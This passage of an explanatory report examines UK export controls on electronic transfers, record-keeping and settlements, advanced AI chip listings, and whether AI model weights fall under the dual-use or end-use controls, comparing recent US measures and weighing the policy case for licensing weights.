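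It is less clear whether the company needs a licence to publish the code. Until publication the code is controlled, and putting it online makes it available to people abroad. ECJU's academic guidance suggests that the company does need one, because it applies the same rule to sending research abroad for publication as to sending it for peer review. Imperial College London warns researchers that publishing controlled technology or software to get round export controls might be a crime. But section 8 protects publication, and the code is already public by the time anyone downloads it. The company would be wise to ask ECJU before publishing.

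### Records, audits and settlements

Enforcement of the rules on electronic transfers depends heavily on exporters' own records. Under Article 29 of the 2008 Order, anyone using an open general licence must record what they sent, when they sent it, the recipient's name and address, and the end user, if they know who it is. They must usually keep these records for at least three years after the end of the calendar year of the transfer, though a licence can require longer. ECJU's inspectors also ask which control-list entry covers the item and who in the company made the transfer.

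Squire Patton Boggs point out that records are hard to keep when an engineer gives a colleague access to a repository, because nothing is dispatched and few company systems automatically record all the details. They recommend keeping logs at the point of access. Failing to keep the records is an offence in itself, with a maximum sentence of two years.

Airbus Operations Limited paid £6,409,388 in July 2026 to settle export control offences. Over a sustained period before November 2022, it repeatedly failed to keep accurate records of technology transfers under three open general licences, and it once broke a condition of a standard individual licence, according to *Notice to exporters 2026/17* (2026). HMRC's *Airbus Operations Limited has paid a record £6.4 million* reports that this was the largest settlement ever for such offences. It was nearly as much as the £6.9 million that HMRC collected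 from 22 settlements in 2022, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The firm found no sign in the published material that Airbus had exported anything without a licence. The case is a poor guide to what another company might pay, because HMRC hasn't disclosed how many transfers were involved or how it calculated the sum.

Airbus reported the breaches itself. HMRC offers settlements only to exporters who come forward voluntarily and whose breach was inadvertent or due to weak internal controls, according to its list of *Agreed compound settlements for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026). Since June 2026 it has named some of the companies that settle, which makes coming forward less attractive. But exporters who stay silent face a growing risk of prosecution. HMRC ran 51 criminal investigations in 2024–25, up from five in 2021–22, according to *NTE 2026/03* (2026), a government notice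 about a company director jailed for illegally exporting goods.

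## Do the rules reach chip designs and AI model weights?

The UK lists control the designs of the most advanced chips, along with some of the software used to design them. It is less clear whether they control model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The entries for computers, and for electronics software and technology, don't mention weights, so an exporter has to work from definitions written for machines and computer programs.

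### How AI chips came onto the list

In April 2024, *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* added advanced chips and quantum computers to the UK's own dual-use list. A chip was listed if it had a "total processing performance" (TPP) of at least 6,000 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

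Ministers amended the chip entry in May 2025. An ECJU notice, copied in Chamber International's *TE 2025/06* (2025), describes the entry as aimed at the chips "most suitable for AI training". The UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) calls the amendments "administrative". By December 2025, however, the entry no longer included the data-transfer condition. This was a substantive change, because under the old wording a manufacturer could have taken a fast chip off the list by slowing its connections.

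On 16 December 2025 ministers moved these controls into Annex I of the assimilated Dual-Use Regulation as "500 series" entries, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025). They did this to align Great Britain with the EU list used in Northern Ireland. The chip entry, formerly PL9013.a.4, became 3A501.a.16.

Further amendments, SI 2026/1150, were due to come into force on 1 December 2026, subject to parliamentary procedure. The ECJU notice on Mr. Sanctions says that they update the controls on chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing technologies", but it gives no thresholds. The figures below are from the December 2025 list, so an exporter should check whether the new regulations took effect as planned and whether they changed any of them.

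### Which chip designs are listed?

| Entry | What it covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3A501.a.16 | Chips | TPP of 6,000 or more |
| 4A507 | Computers and assemblies | Contain at least one such chip |
| 3D006 | Chip design software | Specially designed for chips with GAAFET transistors, and either converts a circuit description into a layout or optimises power or timing |
| 3D003 | Software that models how a chip pattern will print | Specially designed for extreme-ultraviolet masks |
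| 3D507 | Software that recovers a chip's design from electron microscope images | Aligns the layers and generates the layout or circuit |
| 4D001 | Software for developing or producing listed computers | Specially designed or modified for that purpose |
| 3E001 | Technology for developing or producing listed electronics, including 3A501.a.16 chips | "Required" for the listed performance |
| 3E002 | Technology for processor cores | 32-bit or wider arithmetic, plus one of three features, such as more than eight 16-bit multiply-and-add results per cycle |
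| 3E505 | Technology for chips with GAAFET transistors | No minimum performance |
| 4E001 | Technology for listed computers | Development, production or use |

A GAAFET is a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Manufacturers use it in their most advanced chips. The GAAFET technology entry includes "process recipes", the settings for a single manufacturing step. In 2024 the entry excluded all process design kits, the tools a chip factory gives designers so that their designs suit its production line. It now covers kits that include ready-made circuit libraries for certain listed chips.

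The list's explanation of TPP seems to contain a mistake. The UK government gives two examples of a chip that reaches 6,000, one that performs 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The first is correct, but the second has a TPP of only 4,800 (300 × 16). That is the threshold in the equivalent American rule, so the example was probably copied from there. Under the formula, a chip needs to perform 375 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers to reach 6,000. A company whose chip performs between 300 and 375 trillion at 16 bits should ask ECJU.

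Suppose a company in Cambridge designs an AI chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 6,400, so the chip is on the list. The chip's layout file is also controlled, or at least the parts that give the chip its listed performance. The company needs a licence before it uploads the file to a factory in Taiwan.

A version at half the speed has a TPP of 3,200, but its design may still be controlled. Its processor cores may meet the test in 3E002. An older entry, 3A001.a.9, also lists "neural network integrated circuits" with no performance threshold, and 3E001 covers the technology for those circuits too.

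The same company also designs a simple chip that regulates a server's power supply. The chip has no processor core and uses older transistors. If it meets none of the list's other technical tests, the company can send the layout file to a civilian customer in Shenzhen without a licence, unless an end-use control applies. The company must contact ECJU if the customer says the chip is for a military radar. If the customer works for the Chinese navy, the company needs a licence once ECJU has informed it.

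### Are model weights software, technology or neither?

What follows is an inference from the legal definitions, not a ruling by ECJU or a court.

An AI model consists of weights and the code that runs them. The code is software because it is a sequence of instructions for a computer. A file that contains only weights is probably not software, because it holds just the numbers that the code multiplies and adds. Some file formats also describe the order of the calculations, which makes the answer less clear. Someone could argue that the whole file is "convertible into" a form that a computer can execute, which is enough under the definition.

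Annex I gives "models" and "tables" as examples of the forms technology can take, but the information must still be necessary for developing, producing or using some goods. The weights of a general-purpose chatbot don't meet that condition. Even the AI computers listed in 4A507 work without them. So under Annex I, general-purpose weights are probably neither software nor technology.

The articles of the 2008 Order use the much looser "capable of use" definition. A model that can help an engineer design a pump or a centrifuge probably meets it. The WMD control in Article 6 and the enhanced military control in Article 12A are therefore more likely than the dual-use list to cover model weights.

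Specialised models could already be on the list because of what they do. If a company trains a model specifically to optimise timing in GAAFET chips and supplies it with its code, the package may be chip design software under 3D006. A model built to operate hacking tools may fall under 4D004, which covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". A general model that can also write malware probably doesn't, because it wasn't specially designed for that. On the military list, technology includes information necessary for software, so the weights that a listed targeting program needs to run are probably controlled.

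The definitions wouldn't be much of an obstacle if ministers wanted to list model weights by name. Entry 3E225 already treats "codes or keys" as technology when they unlock the full performance of certain motor controllers, which can be used in uranium enrichment. A new entry could treat weights as technology too.

### One set of weights, five cases

Suppose a company in Manchester has trained a general-purpose model for civil use and kept the weights private. The table assumes that the weights count as technology under the 2008 Order but that no list entry covers them.

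| What the company does | Is there a transfer from the UK? | Does a list apply? | Which end-use control could apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Probably, at the moment of publication | No | WMD, in principle |
| Emails them to a laboratory in China | Yes, to China | No | WMD; both main parts of the military control |
| Lets its US subsidiary open them from cloud storage | Yes, to the United States | No | WMD; enhanced military control if the end user serves an embargoed destination |
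| Sends an employee abroad with them on a laptop | Yes, as a physical export | No | WMD; military, depending on the destination and user |
| Keeps them in the UK and sells access to the model | Probably not of the weights, but perhaps of some answers | Not to the weights; possibly to an answer | WMD, including technical assistance; perhaps military, for the answers |

**Publication.** A company that publishes model weights has no particular customer to suspect. Knowing that someone might misuse a model probably doesn't give the company grounds to suspect that it is intended for a weapons programme. That would change if the company's own tests showed that the model gave substantial help with nerve agents and a known weapons programme had asked for it. The public-domain exemption might not protect the company, because it doesn't clearly extend to Article 6.

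**The laboratory in China.** The weights of a large model are too big to email, but sending a private download link has the same effect. The company doesn't need a licence merely because the laboratory is Chinese. If the laboratory works for the armed forces, the enhanced control applies once ECJU informs the company. The company should contact ECJU under circumstance 1 if it knows the laboratory will build the model into a weapon, although the stricter definition of technology leaves some doubt about whether that rule covers weights.

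When the company gives staff at its US subsidiary access to the weights, it transfers them to the United States, even though it owns the subsidiary. The United States isn't an embargoed destination, so most such transfers won't need a licence. The company should still ask what the subsidiary plans to do with the weights. If the company knows that they will go on to a Chinese military laboratory, sending them through the United States first is unlikely to remove the UK export control issue.

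How weights are classified matters least when someone carries them abroad on a laptop. A laptop is a physical object, so taking it abroad is an export of goods even if the file on it is neither software nor technology. But an employee who takes the weights to a conference in Madrid and shows them to no one is unlikely to trigger any end-use control.

**The hosted service.** A customer of a hosted model sends questions and receives answers, but never gets a copy of the weights. ECJU's example of design software offered as a service suggests that this use doesn't need a licence, but that an answer containing controlled technology might. If the model gave a customer in Seoul a working process recipe for GAAFET transistors, that answer could fall under 3E505 unless the recipe was already public. A company can't easily check millions of answers against the list, and ECJU's example doesn't explain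 how to do this, since it involves one program that produces one kind of design. If the company knew that a customer was using the service for a chemical weapons programme, Article 19 might also apply, because it covers any "technical service".

### What the United States tried

The United States has tried to control AI models both by listing weights and by writing to a particular company. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, listed the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations under entry 4E091, where the "E" marks them as technology. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, formally did so in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been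 enforced". There is therefore no record of how licensing weights would have worked in practice.

The second attempt was much narrower. On 12 June 2026 a Commerce Department letter required a licence for foreign nationals' access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. The requirement depended on the user's nationality, as the US "deemed exports" rule does. That rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

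It is disputed whether using a hosted model is an export. The argument against is that the weights stay on the company's servers. US rules treat technology as released when a foreign national can inspect it or someone explains it to them, and a chatbot user never sees the weights. The argument for is that the answers can themselves be technical information, and a model that guides someone through a controlled process may be as useful as the manual. But most answers contain nothing sensitive, so this is a stronger argument for controlling particular answers than for controlling all access.

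The Bureau's November rule restricts remote access to computing power by controlling the chips. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). It also applies to data centres that begin serving such customers after the chips arrive, and those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. A British data centre using chips covered by the US rules may therefore need a US licence to rent them to a Chinese company, even though no comparable UK entry covers the rental.

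### What could a UK letter do?

ECJU could write to a company and require it to get a licence before sending weights to a named laboratory that works for the Chinese armed forces. ECJU could do the same for any destination if it thought the weights were or might be for a WMD programme. In either case the company would need a licence to send updated versions of the weights covered by the letter, but the recipient would keep any copies it already had.

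A UK version of the letter to Anthropic would face two legal problems. First, UK export law has no general rule on deemed exports, so outside the WMD provisions ECJU couldn't require a licence for every foreign national who used a model in the UK. Second, a customer abroad who uses a hosted model doesn't seem to receive the weights. ECJU could perhaps use a letter to control technical answers sent to a particular military user, but a ban on all foreign access would go well beyond the end-use controls.

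Ministers could instead add weights to the list, and they can do this quickly. They made the 2024 regulations on 7 March and brought them into force on 1 April. A list entry would give companies notice and could apply to every destination, but it wouldn't cover the use of a hosted model, because that doesn't transfer the weights.

### Should the UK control model weights?

There seems to be little published debate in the UK about licensing the export of weights. ECJU's notices about the 2025 and 2026 changes cover chips, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, but not weights. ECJU justifies the changes on grounds of national security and the UK's international commitments. The arguments below are therefore mostly general ones, applied to the UK system.

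The best argument for controlling model weights is that nobody can recall a copy. If a British company sends a machine tool to an unsuitable customer, the customer has one machine, which needs parts and maintenance. If it sends the weights of a powerful model, the customer can copy them indefinitely, retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and benefit from the expensive computing used to train it. It is also odd to require a licence for a chip but not for a model trained on thousands of those chips.

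Misuse of advanced models could also do serious harm. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that they could support the development of "more effective weapons of mass destruction" and coordinated cyber-espionage. The Bureau uses this risk to justify restricting access to computing power, but the argument applies at least as well to a finished model.

The case against controls is strongest for published weights. Researchers use them to test models for dangerous behaviour, reproduce results and build tools without paying a large company for access. A licensing rule that covered publication would be hard to reconcile with the Export Control Act's protection for scientific communication. It would also achieve little where a foreign substitute exists. Chinese developers already publish capable models, so a British ban on releasing a weaker one would mostly hurt British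 researchers.

This argument is weaker for closed models that are more capable than anything published. The main difficulty there is enforcement, because weights don't pass through customs and a thief would ignore the licence requirement. Companies already have a strong commercial reason not to send their most valuable private weights to rivals, so a licence requirement would mainly affect transfers they want to make, such as those to subsidiaries, foreign data centres and research partners. Some of these transfers deserve scrutiny, but good security would probably prevent more harm than licensing.

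Any list entry would also need a threshold. The amount of computation used in training is easy to state and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of danger. Developers find ways to achieve the same ability with less computation, and a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a large one trained to write advertisements. A threshold based on what a model can do would reflect the danger more closely, but a company would need reliable tests to know whether it needed a licence.

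A narrow control on the most capable closed weights, with an open licence for transfers within a company to trusted countries, would be easier to defend than one that covered publication. But the UK introduced its 2024 chip controls alongside "like-minded countries", and the United States has now withdrawn its control list entry for weights. If only the UK listed weights, a multinational developer could avoid much of the burden by training and storing its models elsewhere.
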